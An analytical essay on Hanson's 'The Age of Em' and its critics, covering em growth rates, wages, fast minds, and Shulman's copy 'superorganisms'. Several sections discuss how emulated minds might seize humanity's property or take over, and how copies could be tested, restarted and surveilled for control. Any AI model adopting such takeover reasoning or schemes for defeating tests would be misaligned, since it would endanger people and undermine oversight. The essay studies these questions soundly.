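*The Age of Em* uses an economic doubling time of one month. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives about 15 years for the world economy today. Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy nearly 17 million times larger.

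In his Econlib review, Caplan quotes Hanson's two reasons for expecting rapid growth. The first is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took no longer, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if those parts took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could copy itself within a few weeks to a few months. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. If the next jump in growth is similar in size, output will double every week to month.

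Neither reason is very strong. The parts a printer can't make are presumably the difficult ones, and an em economy would have to reproduce computer chips, whose factories now take years to build. The historical pattern consists of two jumps. Hanson's growth paper also cited his own projection from past trends, whose median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. This has not happened. He was very uncertain about the date, and we can't infer from the miss what would happen if labour became copyable, but it is a reason not to rely on the spacing and size of past jumps.

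Caplan thinks the monthly figure is Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, and zoning alone might be enough to slow growth. Even the friendliest governments regulate heavily, especially when a technology threatens people in power. Natural resources and good locations are scarce. If ems turned out to be bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

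Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to show that farming or industry would never take off, yet people overcame the obstacles that delayed both. He also asked whether governments would keep the obstacles in place when removing them might let a city or nation dominate the world. Caplan answered that doubling output every month would mean overcoming an "accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He put the chance of monthly doubling, given ems, at no more than one in a million, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

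In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says that Caplan seems to accept that standard models can predict much faster growth when factories can make substitutes for workers. If so, they disagree about how much the models leave out. Caplan's objection is very strong against monthly doubling, which would require power stations, mines and chip factories all to double every month. It is much weaker against the 18-month figure, and he gives no calculation for his own ceiling. China's economy grew by close to 10% a year for about three decades, despite plenty of regulation and with workers who took twenty years to raise. China was catching up with technology already developed elsewhere, so this doesn't show that the whole world could grow as fast. But it suggests that growth can more than double from today's rate despite the kinds of bottlenecks Caplan lists.

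Growth could also fail for lack of buyers. The essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a case where most people have no money for what firms could make, while the rich already have all they want, so firms cut production and investment. It also describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, people save less, and the capital stock shrinks. A shortage of buyers would be a smaller problem in an em economy than in one run by machines with no needs, because ems would spend their wages on hardware, energy and cooling.

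### Does the result need a human mind?

The wage argument applies at least as strongly to AI as to emulated minds. Of its four premises, open competition and unlimited copying concern markets and law. Close substitution requires a lawyer's skills, which a machine could have without human feelings. Only willingness to accept the pay depends on human psychology, and that psychology holds wages up. A lawyer who wants a decent life for her copies won't make any if the pay is too low to provide one. An AI system that wants nothing doesn't impose this limit, so its owner can rent it out for any price above its running cost.

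Recent economic models support this, because they contain no psychology. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing resources ("compute"), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. (Restrepo has been on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.) He calls work, such as producing energy or food, a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. In his model, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, with or without human help. Humans may keep some other jobs, such as hospitality or live performance.

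In Restrepo's model, nobody's wage can stay above the value of the compute that would replace her. If replacing an hour of her work takes 100 chips running for an hour, and an hour on one chip is worth $2, she can earn at most $200 an hour. Jobs that only humans do pay less than this limit, since firms would otherwise automate them. Emulation puts an upper bound on the limit, because a copy of someone's brain could do her job even if no cheaper program could. If the copy needs 20,000 chips, the bound is $40,000 an hour, which is more than almost anyone earns today.

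This is the same rule as Hanson's, that competition brings the wage down to what a machine replacement costs. But Hanson's wages keep falling, perhaps below human subsistence, while Restrepo concludes that total wages never fall below their level before the change. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If moving them there wouldn't raise total output, they must already be contributing at least as much outside it. Some individuals can still lose badly, especially if their pay was high only because nobody knew how to automate their last remaining task.

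The two models differ because they make different assumptions about how output grows as inputs increase. In Hanson's equation the exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, as if something like land were in fixed supply. As machine workers multiply, each additional one adds less to output, and the wage falls accordingly. In Restrepo's model, doubling every input doubles output. Since compute can eventually do all the essential work, an extra chip never becomes worthless, and wages settle at a positive level.

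Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production also needs some other finite resource, because the workers in the zone would have to compete for it with the rest of the economy. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. But a worker who owns none of these resources could still be worse off, because her wage could fall while the total rose. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that full automation would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, but that wages could go either way, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. So the same rule for wages applies to ems and AI systems, but the rule alone isn't enough to determine whether a human could live on her wage.

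Hanson expects the share of world income that goes to wages to rise in an em economy, while Restrepo expects it to approach zero. Most of this disagreement is about accounting. If an em earns $20 an hour and spends it on running her hardware, the $20 counts as a wage, but if a company spends $20 an hour on running an AI system that does the same work, the money counts as income from compute. The suppliers of hardware and energy receive the $20 in both cases.

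### How owners could still get rich

Low wages would not make everyone poor, because the owners of the growing economy would still receive income from it. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, while humans would continue to consume well above subsistence. He compares humans in this situation to the majority shareholders of a car company, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars.

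Hanson's growth model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year from her job and $5,000 from investments when machines begin to replace workers. Her pay then halves every two years, while her investment income doubles every 18 months if she keeps her share of the world's capital. Her total income falls from $65,000 to about $41,000 in the third year and recovers to $65,000 shortly after year five. After seven and a half years it is about $164,000, almost all of it from investments. She can't spend it all, because she has to reinvest as much as other owners do to keep her share. A neighbour with the same job and no investments would have about $4,500 a year by then.

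Owners might not keep their shares for long. Reason's reviewer expects humans to do well from their investments at first, then fall behind as cleverer ems outcompete them and resources flow to companies that ems control. People with few savings would need help much sooner. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

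## What changes when minds run faster?

In Hanson's economy ems are both numerous and fast, so it is easy to mistake the effects of copying for effects of speed. To separate the two, imagine a single emulated contract lawyer who runs at 1,000 times human speed and whom nobody may copy or back up. She experiences 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in each calendar day, and a millennium in each calendar year.

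If an emulated worker running at 1,000 times human speed sends a draft to a human client at five in the afternoon and he reads it at nine the next morning, nearly two years would pass for her. She can pause or move to slower hardware until he answers, but the work still has to wait. If a contract takes ten hours of thought at human speed and two weeks of other people's time, she can cut the ten hours to 36 seconds, but the contract still takes two weeks.

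Hanson considers it a myth that fast ems would by themselves do much for economic growth. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, one em at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does about as much work. The fast em has the advantage when the work is hard to divide. Hanson imagines a very fast programmer spending a subjective lifetime on one software system. At 1,000 times human speed, forty subjective years of work would take about 15 calendar days.

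### Why fast ems would live close together

Hanson's test for a comfortable meeting in virtual reality is that signals take less time than people take to react. Let the limit be a delay that feels like 0.1 second. At 1,000 times human speed that delay lasts 0.1 millisecond, in which light travels 30 km. The signal has to go there and back, so the other person can be at most 15 km away. In general, the limit is 15,000 km divided by speed, and no improvement in computers can raise it. (Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce 15 km to 10.)

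| Speed | A calendar day feels like | A subjective century takes | Farthest comfortable conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 100 years | 15,000 km |
| 5 | 5 days | 20 years | 3,000 km |
| 100 | 100 days | 1 year | 150 km |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 37 days | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 53 minutes | 15 m |

Physical travel is much worse, since at 1,000 times human speed a half-hour drive across a city takes three subjective weeks and a seven-month flight to Mars takes nearly six centuries. Robot bodies would also have to be smaller. Human reactions are about fast enough to control human-sized limbs, and smaller limbs swing faster, so Hanson gives an em at this speed a body two millimetres tall.

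People already gain from living near customers, employers and colleagues, and Hanson expects the same of ems. They could meet anyone within 15 km in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so traffic would no longer limit the size of a city. He therefore expects most ems to crowd into a few hot, tall cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the space. The distance limit depends only on speed, but a city also needs many fast people, since a single fast lawyer would have nobody to be near. Ten million different people, each scanned once, would have as much reason to crowd together as ten million copies.

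Hanson's typical em speed, 1,000 times human speed, is a compromise between keeping skills current and talking easily across distances. According to the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, an em at this speed can meet people across her city without noticeable delay and can work for a subjective century without much retraining. That century lasts 37 calendar days, during which an economy that doubles every month grows slightly more than twofold. At 100 times human speed, her century would last a year, and the economy would grow 4,000-fold, probably eliminating her trade. At 10,000 times human speed, her career would last only four days, but she could talk comfortably only to people within 1.5 km.

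This compromise depends on the economy doubling every month, and Hanson's evidence for that is weak. If the economy doubled every 18 months instead, a career at about 55 times human speed would be just as stable, and ems could talk comfortably across about 270 km. In his *Variations* chapter, the first ems run at about human speed. Most ems later run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, and speeds may then decline slowly as cities grow wider and signals take longer to cross them.

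### Why bosses would run faster than their staff

Emulated people who often talk to each other would want to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the one below it. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, he argues that managers would run at the higher speeds. One fast mind can do two related jobs without stopping to consult anyone, which may outweigh the disadvantage of switching between them. A faster negotiator also has more time to think before each reply.

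If the staff ran at 1,000 times human speed and their boss at 8,000, she would have eight hours for every hour of theirs, enough for sixteen half-hour meetings. An employee who moved to faster hardware for the meeting would miss less than four minutes of his working day. Hanson suggests that a single very fast em might fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation, which would not require copying the em.

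A faster boss's advantage in planning and argument comes from speed alone, but whether other ems would look up to her for it depends on human psychology. Hanson thinks they probably would, because faster ems would tend to be richer, win arguments and hold the key jobs, all of which bring status among people today. He also expects subordinates to let the boss inspect their emotions while she hides hers, which would mean little among minds without emotions. This would create a class system based on speed, which is one reason he considers weighting votes by speed.

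### Caplan's calculation

Hanson hopes that humans will become the retirees of the em world, living on their investments. He thinks ems may leave them alone because humans and ems will depend on the same legal, financial and political systems. On Econlib, Caplan replied that a small risk in each generation of ems becomes a large risk in each calendar year. Suppose every generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. The chance that this happens within 100 generations is

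1 − 0.995^100 = 39%,

or around 40%, as Caplan says.

At 1,000 times human speed, fitting a hundred generations into one year would give each only ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 of them and the risk would fall to 18%. If each cohort of ems stayed in charge for three subjective centuries, the risk would be under 2%. Caplan writes that ems would experience "millennia" in a human year, so he may have a higher speed in mind. At 2,500 times human speed, a year would contain 100 generations of 25 years.

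The formula also treats the generations as independent, so a long period of peace is no evidence that the next generation will be peaceful. Suppose instead that em institutions have a 90% chance of being sound, in which case no generation robs humans, and a 10% chance of being weak, in which case each generation has a 5% chance of robbing them. The first generation's risk is again 0.5%. After 100 generations the total risk is just under 10%, because it can't exceed the chance that the institutions are weak. But the risk could also grow from one generation to the next if the human share of wealth falls, as Hanson expects, because humans would then be less useful as allies.

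Caplan's generations resemble human ones more than Hanson's ems would. People may not feel bound by their grandparents' promises. The uncopied lawyer has no successors, so she must keep in December a promise she made to humans in January, though after nearly a thousand subjective years she may not feel bound by it either. If operators are allowed to save and restore ems, they can bring back one who remembers signing the agreement. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson also expects fresh scans of young humans to replace old ems. Many of these newcomers would have living human parents, so they might renew ties with humans that the old ems had lost.

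None of this refutes Caplan, because his argument doesn't depend on generations. Even without them, a risk of 0.05% per subjective year adds up to 39% over 1,000 subjective years. But he has to assume that the danger builds up with subjective time. Some of it would, because fast ems could form more plots and change their minds more often in a calendar year. However, seizing land or power stations also takes physical work, which faster thinking speeds up much less.

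Human institutions would also lag behind, which weakens Hanson's hope whatever the exact probability. If two ems at 1,000 times human speed took a dispute to a human court and it needed six months to decide, they would wait 500 subjective years. They would surely set up faster courts of their own and then depend less on the institutions that Hanson hopes will protect humans. A comment on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* compares leaving money invested among fast ems for a year to leaving it for the whole of recorded history. Another comment is more reassuring, on the grounds that people who have not retired are too loose a group to organise a robbery of those who have, just as right-handed people, also a large majority, have never joined together to rob the left-handed.

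Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that "a reasonable hope" is very different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. After he and Caplan debated in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant at most 30%, which is still nearly as worrying. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks employers would choose docile people to copy.

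### Growing old by April

Other predictions about fast ems depend on what centuries of experience would do to a human mind. Hanson expects that within a few subjective centuries ems would become too inflexible to compete, and in a short account for MIT IDE he puts a useful career at perhaps one century. If an em lawyer starts work on 1 January at 1,000 times human speed, she finishes her first subjective century in early February and her third around 20 April. Her employer could then start again from an archived copy of her younger self, but without one would get only a few months of useful work from her.

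Nobody has observed a human mind at the age of 300, and mental ageing in people also comes with ageing brain tissue, which a program wouldn't have. Hanson relies instead on a broader pattern, arguing that complex systems that adapt to their surroundings usually become harder to change. His examples include firms, software and machine-learning systems, which are usually harder to train on a very different task after training on one. If he is right, ageing would not depend on having a human mind, and a fast AI system that kept learning might age too.

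Lemire (2015) questions "Hanson's law of computing", the idea that software becomes less flexible as it ages. In *Why Does Software Rot*, Hanson quotes an objection from a programmer who uses a Java library that dates from 1998 or earlier and has become more flexible through repeated updates. Age alone, then, need not make software rigid. But programmers could understand and rewrite that library, while Hanson assumes that nobody understands an em's brain well enough to rewrite it. Hanson himself makes an exception for generalist species, which have kept adapting for aeons even though their individual members age.

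Boredom and loneliness depend much more clearly on human psychology. When a human friend takes three seconds to answer the lawyer, she experiences a 50-minute wait. She could slow down to have dinner with him, but in two hours she would give up 2,000 hours of thinking, about a year of full-time work. An AI system that didn't want company would not have to choose between company and thinking time.

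An em who can no longer compete could retire by running more slowly, which should be cheap if the cost of running her falls with speed. At a millionth of human speed, two calendar years would feel like about a minute. She would then depend on em civilisation staying stable, just as humans would. Working ems who expect to retire this way have a selfish reason to protect the property of slow people, including humans. Fast minds that never aged would lack this reason, so humans may be safer among ems who age.

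### At five times human speed

Running an em at 1,000 times human speed may be far out of reach for some time. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, the source of the 2026 estimate of 20,000 chips for one em, puts the top speed on that hardware at about five times human speed. The speed is limited because the program would advance the brain in steps of 0.1 millisecond of brain time, and every chip would have to finish a step and exchange signals with the others before the next step could begin.

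At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds for each step. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes roughly 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. Using more chips would shorten the calculation but cost more, and the chips would still have to communicate. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as one round trip over the network. At 1,000 times, light travels only 30 metres during a step.

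The estimate is rough, and its author says that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices. It also concerns chips not designed for emulation. Hanson assumes specialised hardware, and he expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, because brain cells signal far more slowly than electronic circuits. Software might also help, since nerve signals take milliseconds to cross the brain and chips that simulate distant regions might therefore not need to communicate at every step.

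At five times human speed, the client's overnight delay would feel like a little over three days. Ems could talk comfortably across 3,000 km, so they would not need to crowd into one city to avoid signal delay. A boss could still think faster than staff running at human speed, but the range of speeds would be too narrow for a series of classes, each eight times faster than the one below. An em's first three subjective centuries would take 60 calendar years, which would give human courts and parliaments time to respond. Caplan's risk would shrink the most. At 0.05% per subjective year, it would be 0.25% per calendar year, and the cumulative risk would take 200 calendar years to reach 39%.

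Retiring an em cheaply by slowing her down would also fail, at least in its simple form. Slowing her to a thousandth of human speed would save very little, because most of the chips are needed for their memory however slowly she runs. An operator could instead keep her in cheaper storage and run her at human speed for about a minute and a half each day, and she wouldn't notice the gaps.

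## Would copies of one person act as a unit?

Copying an em creates many other people who remember being her. Hanson expects ems to trust their clan, the group of all copies of one person, more than people today trust their families or even their identical twins. He also expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Each of these clans would go by a single name, such as John, and other ems would know well what a John is like.

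This trust would have practical uses. Suppose a John wants a loan to train as a tax lawyer. A bank lending to a human has to guess whether he will finish the course and repay, but the John clan may have records of 500 earlier Johns who took the same course. Hanson therefore expects clans to finance their members, take responsibility for the damage they do and negotiate with employers for them. A clan that pays for its members' mistakes has a reason to supervise them. It could coach each John through a voice in his head, using statistics on how similar Johns had done. It would also have a reputation to protect, since a client who caught one John cheating would be wary of the rest.

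Insurance would work less well. Suppose each of 1,000 Johns has a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000 in a hardware accident. They can cover one another for $500 a year each, and since they all started out the same, few will have joined because they knew they were more careless than the others. But a new tax rule that confuses one John will probably confuse them all, and they would then all claim at once, with nobody left to pay. A John would do better to insure against risks like this with another clan.

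Hanson also expects clans to stop their members from arguing or competing with one another, and to bond better if members rarely meet. This suggests that copies wouldn't naturally get along. When they do, other people may suffer. For example, one copy of John might be too lenient when auditing another's accounts. Hanson thinks such nepotism would be a bigger problem for ems than family nepotism is for us.

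### Caring about a copy and knowing her

Copies might trust each other because they care about each other, as they would about relatives or themselves. They might also trust each other because each knows what the other will do. These two reasons for trust have different effects.

Suppose two fresh copies of a lawyer agree to charge the same high fee. If both keep to the agreement, each makes a profit of, say, $100 a day. If one secretly undercuts the other, she makes $150 and the other makes nothing. If both undercut, each makes $50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

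The dilemma can disappear if the copies care about each other. Cheating always earns the cheater $50 and costs the other copy $100. A lawyer who values a dollar for her copy more than 50 cents for herself will therefore keep the agreement, even if she expects the copy to cheat.

Knowledge doesn't have the same effect. A selfish lawyer who knows exactly how her copy thinks may conclude that the copy will cheat, because she would. Fresh copies in identical positions will very probably make the same choice, so some decision theorists would say that each should be honest, since her own honesty is good evidence of the other's. With these numbers, that reasoning favours honesty if she is more than 75% sure that they will choose alike. Others reply that her choice can't change what the copy is doing in another room, so she gains $50 by cheating whatever the copy does. Cooperation within Hanson's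 clans would be more secure if the copies simply liked each other.

Knowing how someone will behave can also make it easier to mistreat them. Caplan imagines an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel and records what they achieve. The employer then threatens all the other copies with horrible pain if they do any worse. He can predict these workers very well, but there is little trust between him and them.

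In some situations, though, knowledge is enough. In a talk, Hanson describes a president who wants to start a war for reasons that have to stay secret. The president and a sceptical citizen, both ems, each put a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe". The president's copy explains the reasons, and the citizen's copy sends out only a yes or no on whether they are convincing. For this to work, the citizen only has to believe that her copy, who was her a few minutes ago, would judge the reasons as she would and has no motive to lie to her, even if she doesn't love her copy.

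### Copies who last an hour

Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most em work. They would begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks would take about an hour. In his example, a plumber rests until he is ready for work, and then a thousand copies of him each do a two-hour job. Only one of the thousand continues to the next day. After 20 years he remembers a life of leisure, though he and his copies spent about 99% of their combined hours working.

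Hanson estimates that using short-lived copies would reduce the hardware needed by a factor of two or three. An em who works for 12 hours and rests for 12 needs 24 hours of hardware time. A copy who starts fresh and ends after 12 hours needs half as much for the same work. If a normal working day were eight hours, the copy would need a third as much.

Copying an em when she is most alert may save more money. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that people's output varies dramatically with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An operator could save an em's state regularly, find the moment when she worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came in. Suppose our lawyer checks five pages of contract an hour on average, but ten in her best hour, and her hardware costs $20 an hour. In an ordinary day she checks 60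 pages in 12 hours of work, but her hardware runs for 24 hours and costs $480, or $8 a page. Skipping her time off would reduce that to $4 a page, and using one-hour copies from her best moment would reduce it to $2.

Longer jobs are harder to do this way, because a copy who spends three hours reading a case file may no longer be at her most productive by the time she understands it. Shulman suggests saving her again once she has read the file and starting more copies from that point, each with a small part of the job. But whatever those copies learn disappears with them unless they write it down.

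The copies also have to accept that they will end. Hanson compares them to a guest at a party who has taken a drug that will erase the evening from her memory. She could spend the last hour terrified that she is about to die, or she could see the party as an evening she won't remember. He predicts that ems will take the second attitude, whether or not it is philosophically correct, because a competitive world selects for people who do.

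Shulman built a larger argument on this willingness. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. They might do so because they agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than identity, or because they feel as a soldier does about her country. Shulman suggests that such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. His first premise is that such groups would produce much more than groups whose members try to escape deletion.

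Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts could secure most of the same gains. Before being copied, an em would agree that each copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to live. Employers would have to select people who accept such terms peacefully, but that takes much less selection than finding people devoted to a superorganism.

I don't need to be loyal to a firm to accept its terms, and neither would an em.

 

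However, the copy may change her mind about the agreement by five o'clock, and whoever controls the hardware would then have to delete her against her will or let her stay. This conflict seems unlikely to arise often in a job that lasts an hour, because only an hour earlier the copy was the person who agreed. After a year she would have new friends and plans, and the agreement might mean little to her.

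### Divided between clan and team

Other people would find short-lived copies annoying, because an em who deletes the copy that went to a meeting won't remember what anyone said there. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, whose members work together and end or retire together. In markets for mass labour, he expects these teams to socialise mostly among themselves and almost never break up.

Suppose an employer copies a team of 20 different people until there are 100 teams. The 2,000 ems belong to 20 clans of 100. If one of the original 20 is John, each copy of him remembers the same childhood as the 99 other Johns, but shares his job, his jokes and perhaps his retirement date with 19 people who aren't Johns. Hanson expects new teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, and ems to put most of their personal energy into their team and job, because they can take their clan for granted.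 If his clan and his team wanted different things from him, John wouldn't necessarily side with his clan.

Hanson treats part of this question as open. In *Help Me Imagine*, he asked his blog's readers to picture a close community of fifty to a few hundred people, with a hundred exact copies of it made five years ago. The members might want nothing to do with the other copies, or they might study them to learn how many copies of their own marriage had lasted and what the fights were about. They might keep their work and meals similar to those of the other groups so that the comparison stayed useful. But if a few copies of a man ran away, the wives of all the others might start to worry.

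### The same official every morning

Shulman's second premise is that a group can keep its members' aims from drifting apart by restarting them from one saved state. Suppose an operator saves an emulated government official on a Monday. Every day after that, the operator runs new copies of her from that save for eight hours and then shuts them down. Three years later, the copies still have the loyalties she had that Monday, and any two running that day have at most 16 hours of separate experience between them.

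The operator can also test the saved official far more thoroughly than anyone can test a human. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. An operator could offer bribes to 10,000 fresh copies in randomly varied circumstances. If none of them accepted, the chance that the next copy would accept a bribe of the same kind is probably below 1 in 3,000. But the tests cover only the temptations the testers thought of. An enemy who stole a copy could run his own tests, and a bribe that worked on that copy would probably work on all the others.

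Copies with the same aims can still want incompatible things. For example, two copies of a woman might both want to live in the house they remember buying. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that if every em puts the individual first, sharing that value won't produce much of a superorganism. Shulman's partial answer is that an em who cares equally about both of her future copies, and about nobody else, would want them to care equally about each other. She therefore has a reason to accept training that makes them do so, though somebody still has to find training that works.

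Hanson's main objection is that a restarted copy forgets too much. The Monday official knows nothing about the past three years except what she can read each morning. Nobody can merge copies who have grown apart, so if a clan has three lawyers who have spent five years on tax, shipping and patents respectively, it can't combine them into one who knows all three fields. A copy who does every job tolerably well may be much worse at each than a specialist. A clan that always returned to a single saved state would therefore innovate less.

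Hanson also doubts that values are a small, separate part of a mind that someone could copy unchanged into many others. If values are bound up with everything else a person knows, five years of tax law will change what a lawyer wants as well as what she can do.

A clan could save each of the three specialists at the end of her training and run short-lived copies of all three. Their aims would have drifted apart for five years but would drift no further. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepts something close to this. He expects that workers doing some range of tasks will often all be copies of one intensely trained em, and that they will share values more easily and "can coordinate a bit better" as a result. He sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. The concession is still significant, because he also expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

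### How much like copies are twins?

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies of a person that anyone can study. *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017) explains that they come from one fertilised egg that splits within 14 days of conception, and share all their genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share half their genes on average, like other siblings. If similarity makes people cooperate, identical twins should cooperate more than fraternal twins.

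In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma, with each twin facing the other. Identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously than fraternal twins. Because genes need not affect cooperation directly, Segal and Hershberger also examined whether this pattern was related to the twins' social closeness and similarity in IQ.

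There seems to be no direct replication, and a slightly earlier experiment had a more awkward result. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, gave a marble-pulling task to 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged seven to nine. The identical pairs competed less than the fraternal pairs when the twins had to take turns at winning marbles, as expected, but markedly more when every success rewarded both twins, fighting over which end of the apparatus to use. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither twin in an identical pair was securely dominant.

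This is a small study of children, but it illustrates Hanson's point that people can want the same outcome and still fail to act together. The problem might be worse for copies. If two people who think exactly alike reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, both will step forward or both will wait. They need some difference or a rule about who goes first.

Other twin research examines how well one twin's behaviour predicts the other's, rather than whether twins are kind to each other. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins play for real money and attributed more than 40% of the variation in refusals to genes (*Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*). According to Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*, the players would accept about a third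 of the pot on average, and an identical twin's minimum helped predict the other twin's, but a fraternal twin's did not.

Even so, one identical twin's minimum does not predict the other's very well. If genes account for 40% of the variation and a shared upbringing for almost none, the two minimums have a correlation of about 0.4, and knowing one would reduce the typical error in guessing the other by only about 8%.

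A copy should be much easier to predict than a twin. Twins aged 40 have 80 years of separate experience between them, while copies of a 40-year-old who parted a week ago have only two weeks, and they share four decades of memories. So the twin studies probably understate how well copies would know each other.

It is unclear whether the twin experiments understate how much copies would care about each other. Most twins grow up together, and their affection may come partly from a childhood spent as two people. Two new copies would remember the same childhood but would never have met. They may also both have a claim to the same husband and home, which twins do not. The experiments used money and marbles as stakes, so they tell us little about whether anyone would agree to be deleted for a copy's sake.

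### Would the most united clans win?

Shulman's third premise is that competition would favour superorganisms. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one group of ems outbid the rest for it. Ems who refused to end when their task was done could then find existence unaffordable. (Whether human values would survive this is a separate question.)

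The advantage could also grow over time. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keeping the best students as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Some of what teachers learned would work only on that clan, so rivals couldn't use it. A superorganism could also charge a lot for its improved workers without help from the courts, because no member would make unauthorised copies and drive the price down.

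Hanson replies that farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and that more efficient farmers often displaced the others. Farmers dealt with this competition through property, contracts and trade. Ems would need property law anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law within a clan would take little extra effort. Making ems more loyal might have greater drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long been fitting human minds to loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that pushing minds further in that direction would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

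Human history gives each of them some support. *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015) compares China, where people cooperated mainly through clans over the last millennium, with Europe, where they relied on corporations. It finds that moral commitment within a group makes agreements easier to enforce, which supports Shulman's view. But European corporations brought together people who were not kin, so large-scale cooperation evidently doesn't require everyone to be related.

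Hanson's argument seems stronger for ordinary production. If a firm can hire short-lived copies by contract, it too can check a page for $2, and the superorganism saves only what the firm spends on lawyers and supervision. If that is 3% of costs, a loss of agility that slowed the superorganism's members by 5% would more than cancel the saving. Nobody knows either number, and in a very competitive market small differences would determine which organizations survived.

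Contracts are much less useful where no court can enforce them, as in war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would see this as a 90% chance of death, but Shulman says that a superorganism able to replace its members once it has built new hardware would find it no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. Hanson agrees that the gains from coordination can be huge in war, but he questions how much of that coordination depends on shared values.

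### From a clan to a world government

Shulman finally considers very large scales, where a ruler could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies of one saved person, replacing each copy after a short shift. A copy could watch each of the remaining residents. Shulman thinks this system could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a liberal constitution, but it could also enforce a permanent tyranny.

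Constant surveillance would be expensive. If the watchers ran at the same speed as the people they watched, they would use half of all the hardware, and most ems can barely afford their own. Watching each resident for a random 1% of the time would cost about a hundredth as much and might frighten people nearly as well.

Hanson answers that small groups share values much more than large ones do, both in nature and in human organisations. A brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more than a nation. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that united groups of ems would be somewhat larger than united groups today.

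This is a good reply to the idea that a whole civilisation would come to want the same things. It works less well against an army of guards copied from one saved state, because each guard lives for only a day. Unlike a brain cell or a distant cousin, she has no time to adapt to her own place and specialise. This method is limited to jobs that someone can do with a day's briefing, such as searching a building or checking accounts. She would struggle to run a foreign ministry. Hanson allows for much of this in his own book. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because rulers could put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of high trust.

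Shulman also describes how two governments that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program whose code both sides could read. All the members would see the same evidence, and each could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could smuggle out a code. Operators would regularly return them to their saved states so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. Each government would have to trust its own inspectors, but it wouldn't need to share any values with the other side. He thinks repeating the arrangement among many governments could produce a single world authority. The governments would still have to agree on a treaty first, and reliable inspectors don't give them a reason to sign it.

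### Taking the human feelings out

Even if the copies were minds that felt nothing for one another, the John clan could still use its records to decide which members to lend to. An operator could still test a saved official, restart her every morning and send her to inspect a foreign laboratory. The sealed safe would work as long as the copy had no reason to lie. All of this depends on the copies having recently started from the same state, so it should apply to any mind that people can copy.

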